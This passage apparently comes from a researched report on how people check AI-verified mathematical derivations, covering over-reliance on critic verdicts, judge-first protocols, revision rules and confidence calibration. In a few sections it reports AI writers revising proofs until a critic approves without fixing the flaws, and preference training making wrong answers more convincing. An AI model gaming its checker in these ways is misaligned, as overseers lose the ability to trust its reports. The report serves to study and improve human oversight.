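Flaws the critic misses may well be harder for the checker to catch than other flaws, although the calculation so far assumes they are not. Suppose an unaided checker would catch 60% of all the flaws but only 30% of the 50 that the critic misses, because those are subtle. Then 35 of those 50 get through even if the checker ignores the verdict.

Suppose a critic wrongly approves 50 flawed derivations, and checkers who see its verdict catch 20% of them, so 40 get through. Without the verdict, the same checkers catch 60% of flawed derivations overall but would catch only 30% of these 50. Judged by the overall rate, the verdict seems to have caused 20 extra misses, but it caused only 5. To estimate over-reliance, researchers need the unaided detection rate on the derivations the critic wrongly approved.

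AI critics share blind spots. Nie and colleagues found that taking more votes from the same model soon stops helping. More votes give a better estimate of how likely the model is to reject a solution, but they don't make it better at seeing the flaw. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an early draft of a number theory paper in which twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors. Nie and colleagues' system, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one that affected three places. Liu helped to write both that system and the paper, and picked the example to show what the system can do, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It does show that agreement among several strong critics can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

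Varying an AI critic's instructions helps more than repeating them. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that would lead gpt-oss-120b to find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model found the errors in all but a few of the proofs using 12 prompts together, and in 108 using the strictest prompt alone.

It is less clear how often critics and people make the same mistakes. In the fact-checking experiments by Si and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, unaided people did worse on the items that the AI got wrong. The results in *Justified or Just Convincing?* suggest less overlap. Its students were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answers, and AI judges that could reason first were right 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would score roughly 0.47 on a set where half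 the answers were right. But the set had only 40 items, all problems with a definite answer, so the calculation may not hold for proofs.

People and critics can both miss a flaw by repairing it without noticing. Naik and colleagues found that models sometimes approve an incomplete proof after supplying the missing argument themselves. Inglis and Alcock describe an earlier study by Keith Weber in which mathematicians sometimes bridged gaps in a proof with examples or informal arguments. This is reasonable if the gap is harmless, but a reader who fills gaps out of habit won't notice a serious one.

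In Schmitt and colleagues' cases, by contrast, people caught what the critic had missed. When the researchers later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to review the wrongly accepted solution, it partly identified the weak spot but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as serious after it was shown a human solution. On two other problems, the system solved an easier version of the question. Its critic was unlikely to object because it had interpreted the question in the same way as the model that wrote the solution, but the mathematicians who had submitted the problems noticed. Checkers who know the intended question before they read the derivation are therefore more likely to catch what a critic misses.

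### Derivations rewritten until the critic approves

A critic's miss rate on a test set can be much lower than its miss rate in use if the writer can keep revising its proof. In ProofCouncil, the writing model revises in response to the critic's objections until the critic accepts the proof. Some revisions fix the error, but others may only make it harder to spot.

Suppose the writer can submit up to five versions of each of the 200 flawed derivations, all still flawed, and the critic has an independent 25% chance of missing the flaw each time. The chance that it approves at least one version is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, so the number of flawed derivations with a verdict of "correct" rises from 50 to 153. A checker who always followed the critic would let through all 153, nearly twice the 80 that an unaided checker would miss. A checker who caught 60% of flaws without relying on the verdict would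 let through 61 of them.

Real verdicts on successive versions aren't independent, because a critic that spots a flaw once will often spot it again, and this slows the rise. But a critic that remembers earlier rounds may also become more likely to accept a flawed solution. On one problem, the critic in ProofCouncil kept its conversation history and accepted seven different versions of an incomplete solution. A fresh copy of the same model, without that history, rejected all seven. Schmitt and colleagues require the fresh copy's approval before the system returns a solution, so it returned none of them.

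Training can produce a similar effect without any rewriting. *Justified or Just Convincing?* compared versions of a small model before and after preference training, which teaches a model to write answers that raters prefer. The researchers looked at wrong answers to school-level maths problems that AI raters had accepted without seeing a justification. After reading the justifications, the raters rejected 72% of these answers for the version before preference training and 60% for the version after it. The researchers suggest that the training made the justifications for wrong answers more convincing. Nobody has tested whether the drop in rejections is as large for human checkers.

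If the checker receives only derivations the critic has approved, every one is marked "correct." The verdict then can't help the checker decide which derivations to read carefully, but it can still make the checker less careful.

### Measuring over-reliance

Researchers can measure over-reliance only if they know which derivations are flawed, and the easiest way to know is to plant the flaws. For example, a derivation concluding that the minimum value of x + 4/x is 4 is sound if the problem asks about all x > 0, but changing the condition to x ≥ 3 makes the same derivation flawed. If checkers catch the flaw 60% of the time without a verdict and 20% of the time when shown a verdict of "correct", the over-reliance is 40 percentage points. The test should also include the sound version, because a verdict that makes people less willing to object will look harmful on flawed derivations and helpful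 on sound ones.

Experiments with planted errors can mislead if researchers also make up the critic's verdicts. Flaws that a real critic would catch at once are probably easier for people to catch too, so an experiment that labels them "correct" would overestimate how many false approvals checkers catch in practice. Researchers would get a better estimate by running a real critic on many planted flaws and keeping only the ones it approves.

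Natural errors avoid the problem of artificial flaws, but their labels are less certain. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests critics on mathematics papers containing errors that their authors later corrected. These errors resemble the ones that survive checking, because the authors had missed them at first. A paper may also contain errors that its authors never found or mentioned, so some of a critic's apparent false alarms may be correct. The researchers therefore treat their false-alarm counts as upper bounds.

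Realistic studies also need many readings. At a true detection rate of 60%, estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 judgements of wrongly approved derivations. If only 6.5% of the approved derivations are flawed, as in the worked example, those 100 judgements require about 1,500 readings. Planting more flaws would reduce the number of readings but make the error rate unrealistic.

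*Justified or Just Convincing?* offers a score that doesn't reward blind agreement. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time. The researchers therefore sort the cases into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater would have judged it correctly without the justification. The score is the plain average of the rater's accuracy with the justification in each group. A rater who accepts everything gets 100% on the two groups of right answers and 0% on the two groups of wrong ones, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing.

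Flaws can be sorted the same way when the checker sees a critic's verdict instead of a justification. In the worked example, an unaided checker would catch 120 of the 200 flaws and miss 80. If the critic misses a quarter of each group, its verdict affects the two groups differently.

| How the checker treats approvals | Caught of the 120 they would catch unaided | Caught of the 80 they would miss unaided |
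|---|---|---|
| Reads as if there were no verdict | 120 (100%) | 60 (75%) |
| Detection after approval falls to 20% | 100 (83%) | 60 (75%) |
| Always follows the critic | 90 (75%) | 60 (75%) |

The right-hand column measures the critic's help, which is the same in all three rows because the checker accepts its rejections. The other column measures the harm, since the checker would have caught every flaw below 120 without the critic. In the average of the four groups, a gain in one column can cancel a loss in the other, so the separate figures are more useful. The average also weights the groups equally, however common their cases are, so it can't be used to predict how many errors will get through in practice.

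The main practical difficulty is finding out what each checker would have decided without help, because nobody can check the same derivation fresh both with and without the verdict. In the study behind the score, no student saw the same item in both forms, and AI raters did the sorting. With human checkers, random assignment to the two groups can estimate how many fewer flaws people catch overall when they see the verdict, but identifying which checker would have caught which flaw requires recording each checker's judgement before the verdict appears.

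## Does it help to hide the verdict until the person has judged?

Hiding the verdict until the checker has recorded a judgement makes over-reliance measurable. It might also reduce over-reliance, because a checker who has already found a flaw has a reason to doubt a verdict of "correct". In some experiments outside mathematics, people who thought about a question before seeing the AI's advice followed less of its wrong advice. They also seem to have ignored more of its good advice, and one group of radiologists barely used the AI's advice. No experiment appears to have tested this approach on people checking derivations with a critic's verdict.

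### Four ways to divide the work

| Protocol | Steps | What goes on record | Which wrongly approved derivations it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict at once | The checker sees the derivation and the verdict together, then decides | The final decision | Those where the checker notices the flaw despite the verdict |
| Verdict on request | The checker sees the derivation alone and can reveal the verdict before deciding | The final decision, and whether the checker asked | Those the checker settles without asking, and any flaw noticed despite the verdict |
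| Judge first | The checker records a judgement, sees the verdict and may revise | Both decisions, and so every change of mind | Those where the checker finds the flaw and keeps objecting |
| Separate judgements | The checker and the critic judge without seeing each other's result, and a third person settles disagreements | Two independent judgements and the ruling | Those where the checker finds the flaw and the third person agrees |

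Radiologists call software a "concurrent reader" if its marks appear with the image from the start, and a "second reader" if the radiologist reads the image alone before seeing the marks.

Hiding the verdict until the person has judged makes a difference when only the checker or only the critic would find a flaw. If both would miss it, no protocol catches it. If only the checker would find it, showing a verdict of "correct" early is risky because it may keep them from looking or make them drop their objection. Hiding the verdict has its own risk when only the critic would find the flaw, since a checker who has already judged the derivation sound may be less willing to take the critic's rejection seriously.

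### Meals, loans and defendants

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these protocols on 199 crowdworkers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested a swap and estimated how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar the flavour would be. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals.

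Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it. The researchers call these obstacles "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. Results for the three obstacles are combined.

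| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On the meals the AI got wrong, people who faced an obstacle followed its suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who didn't. The obstacles restored a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when they saw the suggestion at once.

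Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, even though the obstacles added 19 points on the quarter that the AI got wrong. Participants must therefore have done worse on the meals the AI got right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those meals, which is under-reliance. With effects of this size, an obstacle raises total accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. Only 6.5% of the approved derivations in the earlier example of 1,000 were flawed, so obstacles like these would cause more mistakes than they prevented. They could still be worthwhile, because letting a flaw through usually does more harm than reading a sound derivation twice.

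Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three obstacles, and only about 45 people saw each one. The experiment therefore can't show that having people record a choice first works better than making them wait 30 seconds without recording one.

A larger experiment did favour judging first. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports on 1,156 crowdworkers who assessed criminal defendants and 732 who assessed loan applicants. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated the chance that the defendant would break the terms of release before trial, or that the borrower would default. Some saw only the profiles, and the rest also saw an algorithm's estimate, presented in one of five ways. People who made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then estimated again did best in both settings.

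The scores left little room for improvement. On the defendants, participants averaged 0.768 on a scale where 1 is perfect and answering "50%" every time earns 0.75. The algorithm scored 0.803. None of the five arrangements led people to rely more on the algorithm when it was more accurate, so judging first may have helped them average two estimates without helping them spot a bad one.

### Radiologists who diagnosed first

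*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a percentage for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above in red. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the image, while the other eight recorded their diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing it.

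When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag immediately agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. The flag's effect is clearer among findings that the AI rated close to 60%, the threshold for flagging. Radiologists who saw the output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a gap of 28 points. Those who diagnosed first reported 25% and 40%, a gap of 15 points. Because they decided before seeing any flags and seldom revised, their gap probably reflects real differences between the findings. The additional 13 points in the other group are a rough estimate of how much the flag itself swayed them.

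A flag resembles a verdict of "incorrect", and the absence of a flag is closer to a verdict of "correct". The findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most help separate the two, because the right answer was least in doubt there.

| | AI output at once | AI output after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
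| Accepted the AI's false flags | 41% | 36% |
| Missed problems that the AI had also missed | 27% | 25% |

The last row is the closest parallel to a false approval, and hiding the output made almost no difference there. The standard errors are 4 and 7 points, so the study can't rule out a useful effect, but it provides no evidence of one. Most of the gain came from resisting false flags. This fits the earlier evidence that people respond differently when an aid flags something falsely than when it flags nothing, and it gives less reason to expect that hiding the verdict would help people catch many wrongly approved derivations.

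Diagnosing first also left the AI with almost no influence. The eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, and they adopted the AI's answer in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. The AI was 94% accurate and the radiologists 90%, so they rejected some correct advice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that later advice is easier to disregard because reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort.

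The study was small, and the researchers used a looser significance threshold than usual (p below 0.1). Before analysing the data, they estimated that the study had about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected. An earlier experiment by Fogliato and other colleagues, with laypeople, found no difference between the two orders.

### A first answer without work

In a study of skin lesions, many people replaced their own answer with the AI's even though everyone judged first. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to classify 15 photographs as cancer or benign. Participants learned some warning signs, then gave an answer and rated their confidence in it before seeing the AI's answer and answering again. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 photographs. Participants were right 53% of the time before seeing its answer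 and 67% after.

On the three photographs that the AI got wrong, 86 of people's 150 first answers (57%) differed from the AI's and so were right. People then switched to the AI's wrong answer in 46 of those 86 cases, and their accuracy fell to at most 31%.

The published totals also show that people first disagreed with the AI's correct answers 289 times and switched to them in about 150 of those cases. So people adopted the AI's answer in about half of all disagreements, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose because the AI was usually right, not because a second look helped them tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

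When the first answer matched the AI's, people changed it in only 6 of 375 cases, and those who kept it became about 14 points more confident on a 100-point scale. This suggests that a checker who accepts a flawed derivation and then sees the AI's verdict of "correct" will almost never change their answer and will become more confident in it.

Cao and colleagues showed the AI's confidence to some participants as a percentage, to others as a frequency ("in 100 samples like this ..."), and to a third group not at all. Across the groups, people abandoned a right answer for a wrong one at rates from 44% to 61%, a difference that chance could explain. People shown frequencies did switch more often when the AI was more confident. No group saw the AI's answer from the start, so we can't tell from this study how much judging first helped, if at all.

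The closest test with a language model is Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, where everyone also answered first, and people still often moved towards the chatbot's wrong answers. In both studies, people's first answers to two-choice questions were right little more than half the time, so it was sensible for them to defer to a source that was usually right.

The radiologists had seen what they were reporting and nearly always kept their diagnoses. They differed from the laypeople in skill, in how much effort it took to revise, and in how much they trusted the AI, so the contrast doesn't prove that working through a problem first protects people from wrong advice. But it does suggest that a first answer protects little if the person has no reasons for it. For example, a checker who clicks "sound" after ten seconds to reveal the verdict has judged first but has nothing to weigh against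 the verdict.

### What a first pass should record

Judging before seeing the verdict can protect the checker only if it leaves them with reasons they can return to. For a derivation, that could mean marking each step as "follows", "doubtful" or "not checked", naming the first doubtful step and explaining the doubt in a sentence. The organisation would also learn from the marks whether the checker had examined the flawed step.

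The checker should be able to mark a step as unread. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how someone with limited time can accept or reject an argument by checking parts of it. In one example, an organiser checks one of a conference schedule's J requirements, chosen at random. If the schedule has a conflict, the chance of finding it is at least 1 in J.

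If a derivation has 20 steps and one is false, a checker who reads five at random has a 25% chance of reading the false one, and must then recognise the error. Random selection matters because checkers who choose for themselves may read the opening steps or the easy ones, and a model that rewrites its work until a critic approves may leave the error elsewhere. Since 25% is still low, a "not checked" label on the other 15 steps should count as a warning to anyone who uses the result.

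Zhang and colleagues prove that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a checker wrongly doubts 2% of sound steps, they will doubt at least one step in about a third of sound 20-step derivations. A "doubtful" mark should therefore lead to a closer look at the step, not automatic rejection.

An organisation also should not divide the steps among several people. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The x + 4/x derivation would probably fool such judges too. The checker should see the whole derivation and write down the problem's conditions separately from the steps.

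Experts may also disagree more about detailed marks than about the overall judgement. In Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), *IMProofBench*, mathematicians grade model-written proofs of research-level problems without knowing which model wrote them. They give each proof an overall score from 0 to 3 and eight yes-or-no marks for features such as faulty logic, calculation errors and useful insights. When several people graded the same answer, they agreed on about 90% of the overall scores but less consistently on the yes-or-no marks. The detailed marks in a first pass may therefore be more useful to the checker than for comparing checkers.

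Checkers can also usefully record how probable they think it is that the derivation is flawed, before and after they see the verdict. These estimates can show a large loss of doubt that a choice between "sound" and "flawed" may miss. Green and Chen measured how far each person moved from their first estimate towards the algorithm's. Someone who begins at 20%, sees 60% and ends at 40% has moved halfway. A probability doesn't show why the checker doubted the derivation, so it can't replace the marks on the steps.

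Software can also make people do some of the reading without hiding anything. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, gave Google's video moderators hints from the start about which stretches probably broke the rules. Moderators accepted 35% of the hints, and 56% of the violations they marked lay outside the hinted stretches, so they were still looking elsewhere. Deodhar and colleagues suggest requiring moderators to watch some share of the hinted stretches, so that they don't accept hints unseen. But a person can open a step without checking it, and the hints never marked a whole video as fine.

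### Rules for changing the first judgement

Once the critic's verdict appears, an organisation can let checkers revise their judgments freely, ask them to give a reason for any change, or allow changes only from "sound" to "flawed". The choice of rule matters a great deal, as the earlier example of 1,000 derivations shows. With the same critic and checker, suppose that the checker also wrongly rejects 10% of the sound derivations and makes mistakes unrelated to the critic's.

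The checker and the critic then disagree about 234 derivations, of which 90 are flawed. They both accept 668, including 20 flawed ones that the checker would miss under any revision rule. The outcome for the disputed derivations depends on the rule and on how often the checker adopts the critic's verdict when they disagree. The radiologists adopted it about 5% of the time, and the people judging skin lesions about half the time.

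| Rule | Checker adopts the critic's verdict in | Flawed derivations that get through | Sound derivations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free revision | 5% of disagreements | 79 | 80 |
| Free revision | 50% of disagreements | 65 | 80 |
| Only from "sound" to "flawed" | 5% of disagreements | 77 | 84 |
| Only from "sound" to "flawed" | 50% of disagreements | 50 | 116 |
| A third person settles disagreements | – | 56 | 22 |

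The same checker with no critic would let 80 flawed derivations through, so a stubborn checker gains almost nothing from the critic under either rule. The critic helps mainly by rejecting 60 flawed derivations that the checker passed at first, and anything that makes the checker dismiss the critic loses that benefit. A good protocol has to get checkers to keep their own objections while staying open to the critic's.

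Under the one-way rule, a verdict of "correct" can never cancel an objection. For a checker who adopts the verdict half the time, the rule cuts missed flaws from 65 to 50 but raises the number of sound derivations rejected from 80 to 116, because the checker can no longer withdraw a mistaken objection when the critic's verdict is "correct".

Asking for a reason is a compromise, but the organisation has to decide which change needs one. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could write down their reasons when they disagree with the AI on a critical finding and the AI's confidence is clearly high or low. Judges in some places already have to justify departing from a risk score. Such a rule would work against a checker facing a false approval, because it would make objecting harder than agreeing, as the extra typing did for Beck and colleagues' participants. The checker should instead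 have to write a reason when they withdraw an objection, and it should answer what they wrote in the first pass, not just cite the critic's approval.

Sending disagreements to a third person gives the best balance in the table, with few sound derivations lost and fewer flaws missed than under free revision. The figures are based on this person catching 60% of the flaws and wrongly rejecting 10% of the sound derivations, like the first checker. The third person might do better because each dispute comes with an objection to test, or worse because the disputed flaws may be harder than average. This takes 234 extra readings per 1,000 derivations. An organisation could reduce the reading by having the third person rule only on the disputed step, unless the objection concerns something missing from the derivation.

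Fogliato and colleagues describe a one-sided version of this rule that some child welfare hotlines use. Staff need a supervisor's approval to screen out a call about a child whom the system rates as high risk. The equivalent for derivations would be to require a second signature whenever a checker accepts a derivation that the critic rejected.

### Costs, and who benefits

The radiologists who diagnosed first took no longer than the others. Their median time per image was 139 seconds, compared with 152 seconds for the others, and the averages were almost equal. Times varied so much between people that the study could have missed a real difference. Judging first will probably take longer for people checking derivations. A radiologist looks at the image in either order, but a checker who sees "correct" at once may skip reading the derivation, and having to judge first would remove that time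 saving.

People also dislike having to judge before they see the verdict. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately called it useful for 36% of the images, compared with 17% for those who diagnosed first. When asked whether the AI made them faster, the first group gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7 and the second gave 2.5. In the meal experiment, participants found the designs with obstacles more complex, and on the questions the AI got wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A checker who resents judging first can enter "sound" for everything and wait for the verdict, and the organisation's records would then wrongly suggest independent judgement.

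Seeing the AI's output from the start had one advantage, which was that radiologists more often wanted a colleague's opinion when they saw a problem the AI hadn't flagged. They wanted one in 11% of these cases, compared with 6% for radiologists who diagnosed first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Disagreeing with the AI seems to have made the first group less sure of themselves, and some of that doubt was probably useful. Where a third person automatically settles disagreements, the case gets another opinion even if the checker has no doubts.

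The benefits may also be uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. On the questions the AI got wrong, the obstacles raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't a significant change. The researchers conclude that such designs mostly help people who already like to think hard. There is less support for this in their simpler measure, picking the right ingredient to remove, where accuracy rose from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. High scorers also liked and trusted the obstacles less than the immediate suggestions, while low scorers showed no such preference.

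The effect of hiding the verdict at first may depend as much on the kind of judgement as on the kind of person. The radiologists' tendency to follow the flags came mostly from findings that weren't critical for the animal. On those findings, they agreed with 76% of the flags when they saw them at once and 65% when they diagnosed first. On critical findings, they agreed with 67% and 65%. One explanation is that they examined critical findings carefully whatever the AI showed them. Checkers might likewise work through a derivation's main idea but rely on the verdict for the routine lines, and the flaw in the x + 4/x derivation is in the routine part.

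Organisations don't have to hide every verdict. Buçinca and colleagues propose saving the strongest obstacles for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Organisations could also hide the verdict on a random sample to measure how often checkers object when no verdict has influenced them. This would take much less reading time than hiding every verdict.

### The minimum of x + 4/x, judged first

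Suppose a derivation claims that x + 4/x has a minimum of 4 for x ≥ 3, and an AI critic has approved all four of its lines. The person checking it must finish a first pass before seeing the critic's verdict, and can later withdraw an objection only by answering it in writing.

For a minimum, the form should ask for a permitted value of x at which the expression equals the claimed answer. If it asked instead where the derivation uses each of the problem's conditions, the checker could truthfully answer that line 1 uses x ≥ 3 to ensure that x is positive, and then mark everything as sound. The completed first pass might look like this.

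| Entry | What the checker writes |
|---|---|
| Conditions in the problem | x ≥ 3 |
| Lines 1 and 2 | Follow |
| Line 3 | Follows, equality only at x = 2 |
| Where the expression equals the claimed minimum | x = 2, which is not permitted |
| Line 4 | Doubtful, no permitted x gives 4 |
| Judgement | Flawed, 90% sure |

The checker then sees the critic's verdict, which is "correct". To withdraw the objection, the checker would have to name a value of x that is at least 3 and makes the expression equal 4. No such value exists, so the objection stands and goes to a third person, who can settle it in a minute by reading the problem and line 3.

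A checker in a hurry might tick all four lines, write "x = 2" in the fourth row and not compare it with the first row. They would record "sound", see the critic's verdict of "correct" and almost certainly keep their judgment. The form puts the two facts that expose the error on the same page, but the checker still has to compare them. If the critic had rejected line 4 for ignoring x ≥ 3, this checker could change to "flawed" without giving a reason, and the comparison they skipped would take a few seconds.

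## Does it help to show the critic's confidence, or evidence in place of a verdict?

A one-word approval looks the same whether the critic was nearly certain or close to rejecting the derivation, even if the checker sees it only after judging. The critic could report its confidence as a percentage, so that the checker knows which approvals to doubt, or give the checker evidence to examine in place of a verdict. Researchers have tried both ideas on factual claims, school arithmetic and students' own proofs, but they haven't tried showing a critic's confidence in a derivation.

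### What a critic's percentage means

A critic is calibrated if its percentages match the results. For example, 90% of the derivations it calls 90% likely to be sound are sound. An overconfident critic gives percentages that are too close to 0% or 100%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 derivations, the critic approved 770, of which 50 were flawed. Suppose two critics approve exactly those 770 but attach different confidence percentages.

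| Critic | Stated chance of being sound | Derivations | Flaws implied | Flaws present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 98% | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Calibrated | 85% | 270 | about 40 | 40 |
| Overconfident | 98% | 770 | about 15 | 50 |

With the calibrated critic, a checker can read just the 270 approvals marked 85%, which contain 40 of the 50 flaws. If they catch 60% of those, they find 24 flaws, or one for every 11 readings, compared with one for every 26 if they read all 770. The overconfident critic gives every approval the same confidence, so its confidence doesn't help the checker choose which to read first.

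Calibration alone doesn't make a critic useful. A critic that gave all 1,000 derivations an 80% chance of being sound would be perfectly calibrated, because 800 of them are sound, but it wouldn't help the checker find the 200 flawed ones.

One way to get a percentage from a critic is to run it repeatedly and report the share of runs that agree, as Jain and colleagues did. This measures how consistent the critic is, so a critic that never compares x = 2 with the condition x ≥ 3 will approve the flawed x + 4/x derivation 50 times out of 50.

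Asking the model to state a percentage takes less computing, but the answer can be unreliable. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Its stated percentages favoured the right answer for 67.5% of the statements, compared with 66% for calling every statement true. The probabilities that the model assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word favoured the right answer 73.3% of the time. Those probabilities are harder to get from newer models that reason before answering. Developers can also train a model on labelled derivations to output a score.

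A developer can correct a critic's raw confidence scores using cases with known answers. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's scores for about 42,000 labelled statements into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. Labelled derivations are much scarcer. Splitting Kong and colleagues' 888 expert-judged proofs into 200 groups would leave about four in each, so a critic of derivations would need fewer, larger groups and could have only a few levels of confidence.

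The correction also depends on the base rate. Suppose the calibrated critic in the table moves from a set where 20% of derivations are flawed to Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions, where 68 of 72 were flawed, and responds to sound and flawed work just as before. In the first set, a score of 98% meant odds of 49 to 1 that the derivation was sound. The prior odds fall from 4 to 1 in favour to 17 to 1 against, a factor of 68, so the same score now means odds of about 0.72 to 1, or a 42% chance that the derivation is sound.

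### What people do with the number

In an early experiment, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that an AI's confidence score helped people judge when to trust it but wasn't enough to improve their decisions. They suggested that people also need to know something the AI doesn't. In later experiments, Jain and colleagues' raters did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its judgement with a confidence level, and Cao and colleagues' participants often gave up right answers whether or not they saw a confidence level.

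Agarwal and colleagues ran a much larger test. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 of the Wikipedia statements, with GPT-4o's corrected percentage and a search link on the screen. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and could win another $20. They knew that the percentages were calibrated, and they saw the right answer after every statement, which a person checking derivations rarely does.

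They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI. They did better than the AI where it was unsure, getting 62% right on statements it rated at 50%. But whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by agreeing with it.

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements that it rated at 100% than on those it rated at 50%. Part of that gap could be because the statements rated at 100% were easier, so a second experiment with about 2,000 people compared statements with and without the percentage shown. For statements that the AI rated above 75%, showing the percentage reduced the time people spent by about 7 seconds, from an average of under 50 seconds, and lowered the share who consulted an outside source by 11 percentage points. For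 statements rated between 25% and 75%, the reductions were one second and 3 percentage points.

These people followed the AI too little, even though this looks like automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues think the reason is overconfidence. Of the statements that people called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would add only 0.1. They hadn't planned this analysis, and it depends on assumptions about how people combine the two sources. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found that professional radiologists discounted the AI rather than overrating themselves.

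The result conflicts less with Jain and colleagues' than it seems to. Their raters saw only the sentences on which the AI was least sure, where deferring to it does the most harm, and some of the judgements came with the AI's reasons. Agarwal and colleagues report accuracy across right and wrong advice combined, so their participants could have rejected much of the good advice while accepting some of the bad. We can't tell from their figures how often people caught a mistake the AI was confident about.

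The drop in effort only slightly reduced the quality of people's own information. That quality barely changed when the AI was confident that a statement was true. When the AI was confident that a statement was false, the chance that people's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 points, give or take 1.3. Someone checking a derivation may lose more by cutting their effort, because they can't use general knowledge or a quick search to tell whether a step follows.

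*Justified or Just Convincing?* reports a 2026 test of stated uncertainty that used AI raters instead of people. Rewording each model's justifications to match how confident the model should have been didn't consistently help the raters tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

If people make poor use of confident advice, an organisation can stop asking them about those cases. Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing people only the uncertain cases, as in Jain and colleagues' routing, along with the AI's percentage. In their setting, the AI decided alone when its percentage was below 33% or above 69%, which covered a little over half of the statements. The second experiment tested this policy against several others.

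| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's percentage | 68.9% |
| People, with the percentage | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three percentages (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its percentage | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its percentage | 74.9% |

People added about a point and a half to the AI's accuracy, almost entirely through their decisions on the doubtful statements. Seeing the AI's confidence percentage on those statements added 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. This makes sense, because a percentage near 50% gives them little information. Showing three levels of confidence worked as well as showing the full range. This is convenient for critics of derivations, because there may not be enough labelled data to support more than three.

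Involving people helps less as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues reran their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly when using web search. The policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every case while seeing the AI's percentage, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These forecasts assume that people would respond to the newer model's percentages as they did to the older one's.

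The participants were also weak at the task. They scored 68.9% unaided, and answering "true" every time would have scored about 65%. A trained mathematician should have more to add when the critic's confidence in a derivation is low, and probably sometimes when it is high.

### The confident false approval

A critic's most dangerous output is high confidence in a flawed derivation. A checker who sees it will probably read less, and under the recommended policy nobody reads the derivation at all. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because a calibrated critic is still wrong as often as its percentage implies. In the fact-checking experiment, about 19% of the statements that the AI rated above 68% were false, and the policy would accept nearly all of those without a human check.

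The policy is still right for its goal, which is to get as many decisions correct as possible. In the table of two critics, the calibrated critic marks 500 derivations at 98%. A checker who catches 60% of flaws and wrongly rejects 10% of sound derivations would find 6 of the 10 flaws in this group but throw out 49 good derivations, so having them read these lowers total accuracy. Among the 270 marked at 85%, they would find 24 flaws and throw out 23 good derivations, which is about even.

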